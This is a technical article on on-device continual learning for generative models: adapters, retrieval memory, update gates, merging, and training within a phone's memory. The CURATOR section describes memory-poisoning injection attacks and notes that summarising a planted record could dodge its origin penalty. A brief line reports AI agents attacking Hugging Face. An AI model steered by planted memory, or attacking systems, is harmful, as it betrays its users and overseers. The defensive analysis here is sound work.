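# Generative models that keep learning on a device: technical obstacles and the safety of updates in the field

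## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, speech or robot movements after training on many examples. Its maker trains it in a data centre, tests it and releases it, and after that the model normally stays the same. With on-device learning, the model can keep changing after release. MLSysBook's *On-Device Learning*, a textbook chapter, defines the practice as training or adapting a model directly on the hardware where people use it, without a constant connection to central servers. A phone could then adapt its model to one person's way of writing, or a sensor could adapt its model to the site where it stands, and the raw data would stay on the device. Testing gets harder, though, because every device may end up with a different model and the maker has no central point from which to measure them all.

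One example is a phone that drafts replies to its owner's messages and is supposed to learn from the messages the owner writes, so that its drafts sound more like the owner. If the owner writes 30 messages a day, each about 100 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), the phone has about 3,000 tokens a day to learn from, or 1.1 million a year.

### Weights, loss and the gradient step

The language model on such a phone generates text one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) sets out this process in equations. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers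 that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. A phone model may have three billion weights. The base model is the generative model with the weights its maker released.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If the owner wrote "running late, sorry" and the model had assigned "sorry" a probability of 0.1, the loss at that position is 2.3. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would have been 0.69, and with a probability of 1 it would have been zero.

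The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every trainable weight a small distance against its slope:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each update to the weights. In practice, the optimizer, the routine that carries out the update, also adjusts its size and direction using earlier slopes. One round of training consists of a forward pass that computes the loss, a backward pass that computes the slopes, and the update. Ordinary use of a model involves only the forward pass, so a conversation leaves the weights unchanged.

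Nobody had to label anything in this example, because the training target was the next word the owner typed. Training on targets that come from the data itself is called self-supervised learning. In continual learning, the data also arrives over time. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition. Batches of data D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on arrive in order. At stage *t*, the model trains to minimise its average loss on Dₜ alone, but it is then tested on everything it has met so far. A phone's message stream is messier than this, because no marker shows where one batch ends and a different sort of material begins.

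Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. Guo and colleagues measure it for each earlier task by subtracting the model's current score from its best score so far.

Drift is gradual change over many updates, either in the incoming data (for example, when the owner changes jobs and starts writing to different people) or in the model's behaviour. It can do harm even when no single update looks wrong.

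### Four things that people call learning

Much confusion about whether products "learn" comes from using one word for four arrangements.

The simplest way to adapt the model is to add text to its prompt. If the owner tells the model to sign off with "cheers", or pastes in a few old messages as samples, its drafts change, but it behaves as it did before once that text is no longer in the prompt.

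Retrieval memory automates this. The phone keeps a store of records, looks up those that resemble the current message and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The lookup can be crude. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) scored a user's old records by the words they shared with the new item and inserted up to four. Chat assistants that seem to remember their users mostly work this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model consults like an attached file.

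An adapter is a small set of added weights that the device trains while the base model stays frozen. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*, to a large weight matrix *W*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA* and training changes only *B* and *A*. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix holds four million weights. With a shared inner dimension (the rank) of 8, the two thin matrices together hold 32,000, or 0.8 per cent of that. Training still has to run forward and backward through the whole frozen model, so LoRA saves far more memory than computation.

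The last arrangement is to change the base weights themselves, either by training them directly or by adding a finished adapter into them permanently.

For anyone who has to vouch for the system, retrieval stores, adapters and changed base weights differ mainly in how to inspect and undo them. A person can read a retrieval store and delete one line of it. An adapter is a file of numbers in which no particular message is stored in one identifiable place, but removing the file restores the base model exactly. Changes to the base weights are just as hard to read, and undoing them requires a saved copy of the original.

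Quantization, which often comes up alongside LoRA, compresses a model's weights and is not itself a learning method. It stores each weight as a small whole number, often in four bits, and each group of neighbouring weights shares a scale and an offset. Geyko and colleagues used groups of 64, which reduced the model to roughly a quarter of its 16-bit size. Quantization, LoRA and some recomputation during the backward pass together make it possible to train a model of three billion weights on a phone.

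### The update loop

Suppose the reply-drafting phone trains an adapter every night. A responsible version of that routine has seven steps:

1. Collect the messages the owner sent that day, each with the message it answers.
2. Select from them. A forwarded joke is not the owner's writing, and a draft the owner sent without editing is the model's own text coming back.
3. Train a candidate adapter on what remains, while the version in use carries on unchanged.
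4. Test the candidate against the reference release, the fixed and fully tested version that serves as the standard for every later one. The tests have to cover old abilities and safety behaviour (whatever the maker trained the model to refuse, disclose or avoid) as well as the quality of the drafts.
5. Accept or reject it. The tests a candidate must pass before the phone uses it make up the update gate.
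6. Monitor the accepted version in use, since a test small enough to run on a phone will miss things.
7. Reverse the update if trouble appears, by returning to an earlier saved version. This is a rollback.

Researchers have now shown that the training step is practical on a phone. At the speed Geyko and colleagues measured on an iPhone 17 Pro, three passes over a day's 3,000 tokens would take roughly two minutes. However, their experiment trained one adapter per user from an existing history, not through a series of nightly updates that each build on the last.

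It is also uncertain whether the drafts would improve. Geyko and colleagues tested personal adapters on LaMP, a benchmark that pairs each query with one user's past records. On tagging films the way a given user tags them, accuracy rose from 36.1 to 48.8 per cent. When they trained the adapter on another user's history, the gain was only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from knowledge of the person. But on the three writing tasks (news headlines, paper titles and rephrased tweets), the personal adapter changed the score by less than one point, raising it on one task and lowering it on two. That score counts words shared with what the user actually wrote, which is a poor gauge of tone, and two of the three tasks had only about one test query per user. It remains plausible that a phone could write better drafts by learning its owner's style, but there is little measured evidence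 for this so far.

### What ships in late 2026

The language models on today's phones do not keep learning in this way. According to an October 2026 study by Geyko and colleagues, every user receives the same weights, and any personalization comes from retrieving records and adding them to the prompt. In June 2026, Apple announced its third generation of models, including two that run on the device: one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Apple trains them centrally and says it does not use its users' private data or interactions to do so.

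Some products, such as Google's keyboard, Gboard, come closer. Gboard uses federated learning, in which many phones each compute an update from local typing and a server combines the updates. MLSysBook describes the result as an improved shared model, so the training on each phone is meant to improve a common set of weights rather than a personal one.

Apple also lets app developers add LoRA adapters to its on-device model, as *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes. Developers train an adapter with Apple's toolkit, and users download it. Crosley, a developer, says that each adapter takes up about 160 MB and works with only one version of the system model, so developers must retrain it whenever Apple updates the model. A personal adapter would presumably have the same problem, and the phone would have to retrain it on the owner's data whenever the maker updated the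 base model.

Personal Voice, an Apple feature for people at risk of losing their speech, is the one clear case of a mass-market product that trains a generative model's weights on the user's device. Apple released it in September 2023. The user reads 150 sentences aloud, and the device fine-tunes a text-to-speech model overnight while charging and locked. The training changes parts of the component that turns text into acoustic features and every weight of the component that turns those features into sound. In Apple's listening tests with 44 speakers, the synthetic voices scored 3.68 out of 5 for quality, against 3.85 for the original recordings. 9to5Mac describes the feature as current, but Apple's technical account covers the 2023 version, and later versions may train differently.

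Personal Voice shows that ordinary customers will let a device retrain a model while they sleep, but it avoids most of the hard problems. The device trains only once for each voice, so the model can't forget or drift over a series of updates. The user reads from a script, so every recording is already paired with the correct text. No mass-market product is known to retrain a generative model repeatedly on one user's unlabelled data.

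Makers also have a non-technical reason not to let deployed models keep learning. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, said the industry earns trust by keeping weights static, because "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that kept learning could behave differently for each user, which he thinks raises problems of security as well as consistency. According to Transformer, if every piece of user feedback altered the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably gradually undo its original training.

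### How hard is continual learning?

Leading figures in the field disagree publicly about how hard continual learning will be to solve. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" for language models and doubted that anyone would solve it in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had meanwhile said there was some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer reported all four positions and speculation that Anthropic knew something others did not.

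With less than three months of the year left, no public evidence supports Douglas's prediction. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, describes continual learning as still "entirely explicit". Software collects large stores of text files and feeds them into the prompt, sometimes clumsily, as when an assistant connects a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. The essay presents nightly weight updates as a hope for the future. A laboratory could have unpublished results. The word "satisfying" is also vague enough that someone content with good memory files might say the prediction has partly come true.

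Part of the debate has shifted from whether continual learning is a hard problem to whether anyone needs to solve it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the argument that long prompts and good retrieval may replace learning while the weights stay frozen, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Patel describes the same argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* and rejects it. He argues that a record that grows with everything a model encounters is "not scalable", whereas human learning compresses experience, and the compression itself helps people to generalise. In the example of the phone that drafts replies, one year of its owner's messages would fill a context window of a million tokens. Transformer reports that the largest commercial models have windows of about that size, and those models do not run on phones.

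Researchers also disagree about forgetting itself. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" with ideas behind an algorithm that he and Javed favour. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, note that the field has many techniques against forgetting but little theory of when and why continual learning fails, and they offer one. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, thinks the field spent its effort on what turned out to be the wrong problems.

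Even if forgetting were solved, the phone's maker would still need a way to check the updated model. The keynote abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many current methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that does not change.

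## Choosing which part of the system may change

A maker can avoid part of that problem by freezing the base model and letting the device change something smaller beside it. The maker's test results then still apply to the base model, but not to its combination with what the device has added. The choice of which part may change also limits what the device can learn, and it affects how much space the result takes up and whether the owner can later remove a single item.

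| What changes | What it can learn | Storage on the device | Inspection | Removing one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval memory | Facts, examples and past cases short enough for a prompt | About 4.4 MB of text for a year of the owner's messages | A person can read it | Delete the record |
| One adapter | Habits that show up across many examples | A few MB to about 160 MB | Only by testing the model's behaviour | Retrain the adapter without the item |
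| Several adapters | Separate habits or functions, one per file | The same again for each adapter | By testing, one file at a time | Delete a whole function, or retrain one adapter |
| Base weights | In principle, everything an adapter can learn and more | At least 1.5 GB for a saved copy of a three-billion-weight model at four bits | Only by testing | Restore the saved copy and retrain without the item |

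At about four characters a token, the 1.1 million tokens that the owner of the reply-drafting phone writes in a year take up 4.4 MB, about the size of one small personal adapter, plus an index for searching them. Retrieval takes more computation later, because the model has to read the retrieved records again with every request.

Deletion is harder with an adapter. The dependable way to remove a message's influence is to delete the message from the training data and train a new adapter from the original starting point. This can be quick for one person's data. The film-tagging adapters that Geyko and colleagues trained on a phone took a median of three minutes each. But the phone can retrain only if it still has all the other messages, so a device that discards the text after training to protect privacy can't remove a message's influence this way. If the phone updates its adapter every night,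 it must also replace every version made since the message arrived, including those saved for rollback.

Training the base weights takes several times as much memory as running the model. Sparse memory layers are a compromise that confines each update to a few slots inside the network.

### Retrieval, task adapters and personal adapters

The LaMP benchmark gives the most direct comparison of these options on a model small enough for a phone. Geyko and colleagues first trained a task adapter on many users' records. This kind of adapter teaches the model a task, such as choosing a tag for a film, but nothing about the person it will serve. They then tested it, with and without retrieval, on users whose records it had never seen. In the table below, the first four rows give accuracy and the last three give the share of words in common with what the user wrote, all as percentages.

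| Task | Base model | Retrieval only | Task adapter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper the user cited | 50.0 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 71.6 |
| Film tagging | 13.6 | 27.8 | 46.8 | 54.7 |
| News categories | 25.6 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 74.1 |
| Product ratings | 43.7 | 64.8 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| News headlines | 13.6 | 14.8 | 17.6 | 21.1 |
| Paper titles | 33.1 | 33.6 | 45.5 | 48.2 |
| Rephrased tweets | 39.5 | 41.4 | 51.6 | 53.5 |

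Combining the adapter with retrieval gave the best results on every task. The citation task, in which the model has to pick which of two papers a user cited, suggests why. The only clue is the user's earlier writing, which the adapter alone could not access and the base model with retrieval apparently used poorly. Using both raised accuracy from chance to 71.6 per cent.

None of this required learning on the device. A maker can train the task adapter once on a server and ship it to everyone, and the phone only has to look up records. A personal adapter therefore has to improve on a system that is already fairly good.

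In a second experiment, Geyko and colleagues added one on top of a task adapter and put one retrieved record in the prompt. They used different task adapters and prompts, so the scores can't be compared with those in the table. The film-tagging gain of 12.7 points came from this experiment, which ran on a server. When they repeated it entirely on an iPhone 17 Pro, accuracy rose by almost as much, from 36.6 to 48.6 per cent.

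However, that figure counts every query equally, so it mostly reflects the users with the most queries. Averaged over users, the gain was only 3.0 points on the server and 2.7 on the phone. Eight of the 100 users had histories of 100 records or more, and they gained 17 points on average. Groups of users with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4 points.

A long history doesn't guarantee a gain either. Accuracy on news categories rose from 80.5 to 81.1 per cent, and the score on headlines rose from 15.8 to 15.9. Each user had 67 test queries on average, so a shortage of test data can't explain the small gain on headlines. A plausible explanation is that people have stable habits when tagging films from a short list of labels, whereas a headline depends mostly on the article.

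At 30 messages a day, the owner of the reply-drafting phone passes 100 records in four days, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the obstacle for long. Nobody yet knows whether a person's replies are more like film tags or headlines.

The maker can also choose how many of the network's layers the adapter applies to. In the study, limiting it to the last 24 of the model's 36 layers made training on the phone at least a third faster. This kept 91 per cent of the gain over all queries but only 66 per cent of the average gain per user, so the loss fell mainly on people with few test queries, who had little to gain.

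### Deciding what a memory keeps

A retrieval store that only ever grows collects stale and misleading records. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, describe a program called CURATOR that selects records for an agent on a small device. The agent's language model stays frozen. It improves by saving lessons from past tasks and retrieving them later, and CURATOR gives each saved record a score:

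score = (value − λ × harm) ÷ size in bytes

The constant λ sets how heavily harm counts. Value is the product of how likely the agent is to retrieve the record, given its recent queries; how much the record helps when retrieved; and how far the agent has compressed it from the original episode. The outcomes are unlabeled, so CURATOR estimates helpfulness by checking whether the agent's answers agree with one another more often when the record is in the prompt.

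Harm is the sum of two risks. The first is high for a very specific record that is barely related to the agent's current work. The second is high for a record of doubtful origin, such as one that came from outside, reads like an instruction and has not been supported by later experience.

Length counts twice in this formula, in the compression term and in the division by bytes. If the agent halves a record's length without making it less useful or less likely to come up, the value part of its score quadruples. CURATOR therefore strongly favours short lessons over full logs. Wu and colleagues support that preference with earlier research in which summarising a raw log raised its net contribution from −26.1 to +3.3.

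The device fills its memory budget with the highest-scoring records, shortening those that do not fit. It sends a lesson to another device only if the score justifies the radio traffic, and accepts one only if the score is above a set threshold.

Peak memory fell from 286.7 to 107.4 KB on benchmarks in which the tasks changed over time. The success rate of injection attacks, in which a planted record steers the agent, fell from 0.75 to zero. Scoring records by value alone left that rate high, because attackers write planted records to look useful. Wu and colleagues also ran CURATOR on Jetson boards (small Nvidia computers) in a set-up with two robot arms and a hub, where it used 38% to 64% as much energy, memory and transmitted data as keeping everything.

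The storage saving matters little on a phone, since 287 KB is less than a typical photograph. The better reason to curate the records is that bad ones make the agent perform worse. Wu and colleagues report that, after curation, accuracy recovered on the cases where stale or poisoned records had lowered it.

The method's helpfulness score looks fragile, though, because an agent's answers can agree with one another and all be wrong. A record that makes the agent consistently mistaken could therefore score highly. The protection against attacks also looks fragile, because it depends on records being labelled with their correct origin. If the agent summarised a planted record and saved the summary as its own experience, the summary would presumably avoid some of the penalty.

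### When a device runs out of room for adapters

Shenaj, Bohdal and colleagues (2025), in *K-Merge*, take up the same problem for adapters. They imagine a phone that downloads a new adapter whenever its owner asks for a new function, such as summarising in Korean. The adapters arrive one at a time, already trained. The phone has room for *K* of them and has none of their training data. If it simply discards an old adapter, it loses the function, as Bohdal and Ozay, in *K-Merge*, Samsung's own summary of the method, point out. K-Merge combines adapters instead:

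1. The phone compares the new adapter with each stored one. It works out the change that each makes to the base weights and measures how closely the changes point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.
2. If a slot is free, the phone stores the new adapter unchanged.
3. If every slot is full, the phone merges the new adapter into the most similar stored one. When the stored adapter already covers *n* tasks, the result is (new + *n* × stored) ÷ (*n* + 1), so every task in the slot has equal weight.
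4. The phone notes which slot now serves which task, and loads that slot when the owner uses the function.

A variant, K-Merge++, merges adapters that pass a similarity threshold even while slots are free, which saves space for unusual ones later. The threshold was low, at 0.020 for one model and 0.028 for the other, so two adapters can pass it while changing the base model in almost unrelated directions. A slot that serves five such tasks holds each adapter at roughly a fifth of its original strength.

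Shenaj and colleagues simulated the arrival of 40 adapters, covering five jobs in eight languages, on models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights. With eight slots, the merged adapters achieved about 80 to 90 per cent of the score of 40 separate ones, and each merge took less than a fifth of a second. Simply averaging each new adapter with the most similar stored one worked almost as well as K-Merge. With five slots on the smaller model, it reached 0.79 of the separate adapters' score, compared with 0.80 for K-Merge and 0.81 for K-Merge++. The differences were larger when all the languages for one job arrived in a row. Plain averaging then fell to 0.69 and K-Merge to 0.75, while K-Merge++ scored 0.80.

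These percentages somewhat overstate how well merging works. The frozen model would get part of the score without any adapter, so a system that keeps 80 per cent of the score keeps less than 80 per cent of the adapters' benefit. Merging also saves only a modest amount of space. Each adapter took up 27 or 34 MB, so all 40 would have needed about 1 GB, which many phones can spare. Forty adapters of Apple's size would need 6.4 GB, which would make merging more attractive.

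Merging can also damage abilities that none of the adapters was meant to change. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that a naive merge of four public adapters lowered an eight-billion-weight model's scores by 10.5 points on school mathematics problems and 18.3 on programming problems. A method that halved the adapters' changes kept the scores within a standard error of the unmerged model's. Shenaj and colleagues warn that merging can also weaken a model's safeguards, and they recommend testing for this before deploying their method.

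Merging also makes adapters harder to remove. A phone that stores its adapters separately can remove one function by deleting one file. After a merge, it could subtract an adapter only if it still had the original, which it discarded to save space. It might be able to download a maker's adapter again, but it could not recover a personal one.

Other designs make this trade-off differently. *Merge before Forget* (2025) describes keeping a single merged adapter plus the incoming one, so storage never grows, but everything ends up in one file. The method in *HydraOpt* (2025) produces somewhat larger files than a full merge but gives better quality. *Route, Reuse, Repurpose* describes a system that reassigns its least-used adapter when the pool is full. This sacrifices one function to protect the rest, which is easier to explain to an owner or regulator than a merge that slightly changes everything.

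### A robot with a frozen core

Some skills are hard to store as text. A robot that has learned to grip a heavier object needs positions and forces, and a written note would lose important differences of a few centimetres. Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, keep such details as numbers outside the network. Most of the team works at Skylark Labs, a company that develops robots for defence and emergency work, and other co-authors are at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The results are the company's own claims, and those on physical robots rest largely on its in-house data.

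The parts of the system that perceive, plan and act stay frozen after training in the laboratory. The robot stores each new skill in a "competence capsule", which contains a description of the situation, a movement path and the three-dimensional points on the object that the path was recorded relative to. To pick up a cup, the robot finds the capsule for the most similar situation, then shifts and rotates its path to fit the cup's current position. It checks that the path is within reach and free of collisions, moves, and uses its sensors to check whether the grip succeeded.

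The robot saves a new capsule when the base model was unsure, the situation was near the edge of what the old capsule covers, and the movement worked. A robot that can grasp a cup at one distance can gradually extend its range without changing any weights. It cannot learn an entirely new kind of task this way. The robot also deletes unused capsules and merges near-duplicates.

After the robots had worked through a series of varied conditions, success on individual skills rose from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent. On whole tasks, across five physical robots, success rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 points, to an average of 68.0 per cent. On longer missions, it rose from 70.3 to 80.5 per cent. Oddly, missions, which chain three to six skills, succeeded more often than tasks made of two to four. Singh and colleagues say the three measures are separate and can't be combined, so the practical size of the improvement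 is unclear. They also say the physical robots were not retested on the original test set after learning in the field, but two of their tables report scores from such a test.

The evidence on forgetting comes only from simulation. As a robot learned five environments in turn, the capsule system lost an average of 0.5 points on earlier ones, while a LoRA adapter lost 11.4. Some advantage is plausible, because saving a capsule overwrites nothing.

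The test of success is the weak point. Singh and colleagues do not report how often it is wrong, and if it counts a failure as a success, that failure is stored as a skill. New capsules also inherit their success test from their parent capsule, so a bad test can spread. An operator can remove a faulty capsule but would also have to trace and check its descendants.

### When retrieval is enough

Retrieval memory should be the default. It is enough when a few records contain what the model needs, such as a name, a preference or an earlier reply to the same person. A robot can use numerical records in the same way when it only needs to extend a skill it already has. Retrieval is also the better choice for information that changes often or that the owner may want to delete. If the model does a task badly for everyone, the maker should supply a task adapter instead of relying on training on each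 device.

Weights have to change when the useful pattern is spread over more records than a prompt can hold and a few examples can't convey it. The LaMP results suggest that a personal adapter becomes worthwhile at around 100 records, but that figure comes from eight users and one task, so a maker should test whether the adapter helps each user. The phone can hold back the owner's most recent messages for testing, train on the older ones, and compare drafts produced with the adapter to drafts produced with retrieval alone. If the adapter's drafts aren't clearly better, the phone should delete the adapter and keep the records.

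Several adapters make sense when their functions are distinct and the owner may want to remove one. Merging them can wait until storage has run out. Changing the base weights is the last resort, for when an adapter has failed the same comparison and the device has room for a complete copy of the reference release.

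## Fitting training into a device's memory, battery and time

A finished adapter may take up only a few megabytes of storage, but training it can take several gigabytes of memory. During a training step, the phone has to hold the model's weights, a gradient for every weight it trains, the optimizer's running values and the activations, which are the intermediate results each layer computes in the forward pass. In ordinary use, the phone can discard most activations immediately, but in training the backward pass needs them to compute the gradients.

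### Where the memory goes

The table below shows the memory needed to train a model of three billion weights, using 16-bit numbers unless stated otherwise. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two values for each trained weight. The LoRA columns assume an adapter of 15 million weights, as Song and Tang (2025) used on a model of this size in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*.

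| Held in memory | Training every weight | LoRA | LoRA on a 4-bit base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 6 GB | 6 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.03 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Gradients | 6 GB | 0.03 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Optimizer values | 12 GB | 0.06 GB | 0.06 GB |
| Total before activations | 24 GB | 6.1 GB | 1.8 GB |

Training every weight often takes more than this, because training software tends to keep the optimizer values and a spare copy of the weights in 32 bits. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MobileFineTuner*, cite a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion weights, or 48 GB here.

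LoRA removes nearly all of the gradients and optimizer values, and quantization shrinks the frozen weights. Neither does much to reduce the memory used by activations, which grows with the length of the text. On an iPhone 17 Pro, Geyko and colleagues measured peak memory use of 2.3 GB with 32-token training examples and 4.7 GB with 256-token ones, or about 10 MB for each extra token. At 512 tokens, the operating system killed the app. The phone has 12 GB of memory, but iOS limits each app to about 6 GB, even with a special permission for apps that need more.

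Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory that activations take up. In the forward pass, the phone saves only the input to each block (one of the model's 36 layers) and discards everything computed inside it. When the backward pass reaches a block, the phone runs that block forward again from the saved input, uses the activations and discards them. This cut peak memory at 1,024 tokens to 4.1 GB. At sequence lengths where both versions fitted in memory, training with checkpointing ran at 77 to 85 per cent of the speed without it.

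A trainer can also save an input only once every *K* blocks. Geyko and colleagues fitted a formula to their measurements at 1,024 tokens:

peak memory = (8.1 MB × 36 ÷ *K*) + (282 MB × *K*) + 3.61 GB

The first term is the saved inputs, and the second is the activations of the group the phone is recomputing. The total is lowest when *K* is about 1. A standard rule for servers sets *K* to the square root of the number of blocks, which here would be 6 and add more than 1 GB.

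The constant 3.61 GB is about twice the size of the compressed weights. Much of the rest may come from the model's last step, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of 1,024 tokens, the model computes about 100 million scores, which take up about 200 MB at 16 bits each. Their gradients take up another 200 MB. Song and Tang found that memory use peaked at this step in their system.

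Changing the adapter can save memory too. In *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces*, Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026) designed an adapter whose stored activations do not grow with the length of the text. They report that it used 23 per cent less memory than LoRA on graphics processors and 47.8 per cent less on ordinary processors at 1,024 tokens.

LoRA removes only about a third of the arithmetic. Full training does three multiplications for each weight matrix, each requiring about the same amount of arithmetic. One computes the layer's output, one passes the gradient back to the previous layer, and one computes the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA freezes the matrix, which removes only the last multiplication. Checkpointing adds one back because it computes each block's output twice. A phone that uses both methods therefore does roughly as much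 arithmetic as full training without checkpointing.

In Geyko and colleagues' runs, the adapter's own calculations took only 4 to 7 per cent of each step, so making the adapter smaller hardly speeds up training. Raising its rank from 8 to 32 reduced training speed by 8 to 10 per cent. Leaving the adapter off the early layers does speed up training, because the backward pass can stop at the earliest block that has anything to train, but it cut memory use by no more than 6 per cent.

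### Training in one gigabyte

Few apps can count on 4 GB of memory. *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a note by a developer of on-device models, estimates that an app can reliably use about 2 GB of an 8 GB phone's memory. The developer adds that phones are getting less memory because it has become so expensive, and that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less than the Pixel 10 Pro.

Song and Tang, who work at Apple, aimed for 1 GB, including the model. Their method, memory-efficient backpropagation (MeBP), computes the same gradients as ordinary training but keeps most of the data in the phone's storage until it needs it:

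1. Before training, compress the frozen weights to four bits and divide the model into blocks. Prepare a separate forward and backward program for each block.
2. In the forward pass, load one block's weights from storage, decompress them and compute the block's output. Save that output to storage as a checkpoint, then move on to the next block.
3. In the backward pass, go through the blocks in reverse. Load each block's weights and checkpoint again, recompute its activations, and calculate the gradients for its part of the adapter.
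4. Delete the checkpoint and pass the remaining gradient to the block before.
5. Update the adapter, which stays in memory throughout.

The phone therefore needs room for only one decompressed block and its activations at a time. Song and Tang tested this on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, which has 8 GB of memory, with 256-token texts. The table compares the method with MeZO, which needs no backward pass.

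| Model | MeBP memory | MeZO memory | MeBP time per step | MeZO time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 320 MB | 319 MB | 3.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 460 MB | 452 MB | 9.1 s | 5.5 s |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 662 MB | 554 MB | 18.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Gemma 3 1B | 569 MB | 564 MB | 9.5 s | 4.9 s |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,029 MB | 962 MB | 28.6 s | 16.9 s |

Song and Tang describe all five models as fitting within 1 GB, although the largest slightly exceeded it.

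Saving this memory slows training. Decompressing weights took about a third or more of the forward pass and 13 to 24 per cent of the backward pass. Geyko and colleagues' method needed 2.4 GB for a model of three billion weights at 256 tokens, but at its sustained speed a step of that length takes about 3 seconds, compared with 18 for MeBP. Part of that difference must come from their newer phone, whose graphics chip has dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices.

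MeBP becomes less practical as texts get longer. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, going from 128 to 1,024 tokens raised memory from 405 to 994 MB and the time per step from 6.9 to 34.4 seconds. Song and Tang therefore recommend it for short material such as messages and brief emails, the kind of text the reply-drafting phone has. They timed only individual steps on the phone and simulated full training on a server, so their figures leave out the effect of heat over a long run.

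### Training without a backward pass

MeZO, short for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimization, estimates the slope by trial. The phone nudges all the trainable weights a tiny distance in a random direction and measures the loss, then nudges them the opposite way and measures it again. If *z* is the direction and ε the size of the nudge, the update is:

slope along *z* = (loss at *w* + ε*z* − loss at *w* − ε*z*) ÷ 2ε

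new *w* = old *w* − (learning rate × slope along *z* × *z*)

Both measurements are forward passes, so the phone doesn't need to save activations for a backward pass. It doesn't need to store *z* either, because it can regenerate the same random numbers from a seed.

Each MeZO step measures the slope in only one direction out of millions, whereas a backward pass gives the slope for every trainable weight. Song and Tang say MeZO therefore needs 10 to 100 times as many steps. In their simulations on encyclopedia text, models trained with MeZO for 100,000 steps still predicted the next word less well than models trained with backpropagation for 1,000. An MeBP step takes at most twice as long as a MeZO step, so even if MeZO needed only ten times as many steps, it would take about five times as long overall. MeZO did use less memory than MeBP on the phone, by between 1 and 108 MB.

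In *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Katti, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) argue for MeZO by comparing how large a model it and backpropagation can train in the same amount of memory. Full backpropagation stores a gradient for every weight, which doubles the memory needed even before counting activations. By their calculation, MeZO can therefore train a model at least twice as large in the same space. With a context of 32,768 tokens, backpropagation needs about 25 times as much memory as MeZO, or about 5 times as much with checkpointing. A larger model may give better answers even if it learns less from each step.

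Their experiments support this for full training. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights reached 82.0 per cent with MeZO in 12.5 GB, while one with 0.6 billion weights reached 78.2 per cent with backpropagation in 24.0 GB. Both scores were measured after training, so they don't show how much of the larger model's lead existed beforehand. The experiments also ran on an H100, a data-centre processor.

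Katti and colleagues' argument for MeZO is much weaker for an adapter on a phone. MeZO's twofold advantage comes from avoiding gradients, and LoRA has already removed most of them. They also assume that every weight must stay in memory, but MeBP avoids this by loading weights from storage.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, compared backpropagation with MeZO on LaMP's film-tagging task, using LoRA for both. Backpropagation raised the score of a Qwen model with 2 billion weights from 31.8 to 59.0 per cent, while MeZO raised that of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights only from 36.9 to 37.0. On this task, then, giving up backpropagation to fit a model twice the size would have been a poor choice. The two models come from different generations, and a longer MeZO run might have done better, but it would have had to close a large gap of 22 points.

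MeZO is still useful where the software or chip can only run a model's forward pass. This limitation is common on phones and comes more from missing software than from physical limits.

### The missing backward kernel

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Training needs a kernel that ordinary use does not, because the backward pass uses the weight matrices with their rows and columns swapped.

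Each group of compressed weights shares a scale. In the forward pass, the chip can add up a whole group's products and then apply the scale once. In the backward pass, the sums run across groups, so each weight in a sum has a different scale, and the chip has to do the calculation in another order to be efficient.

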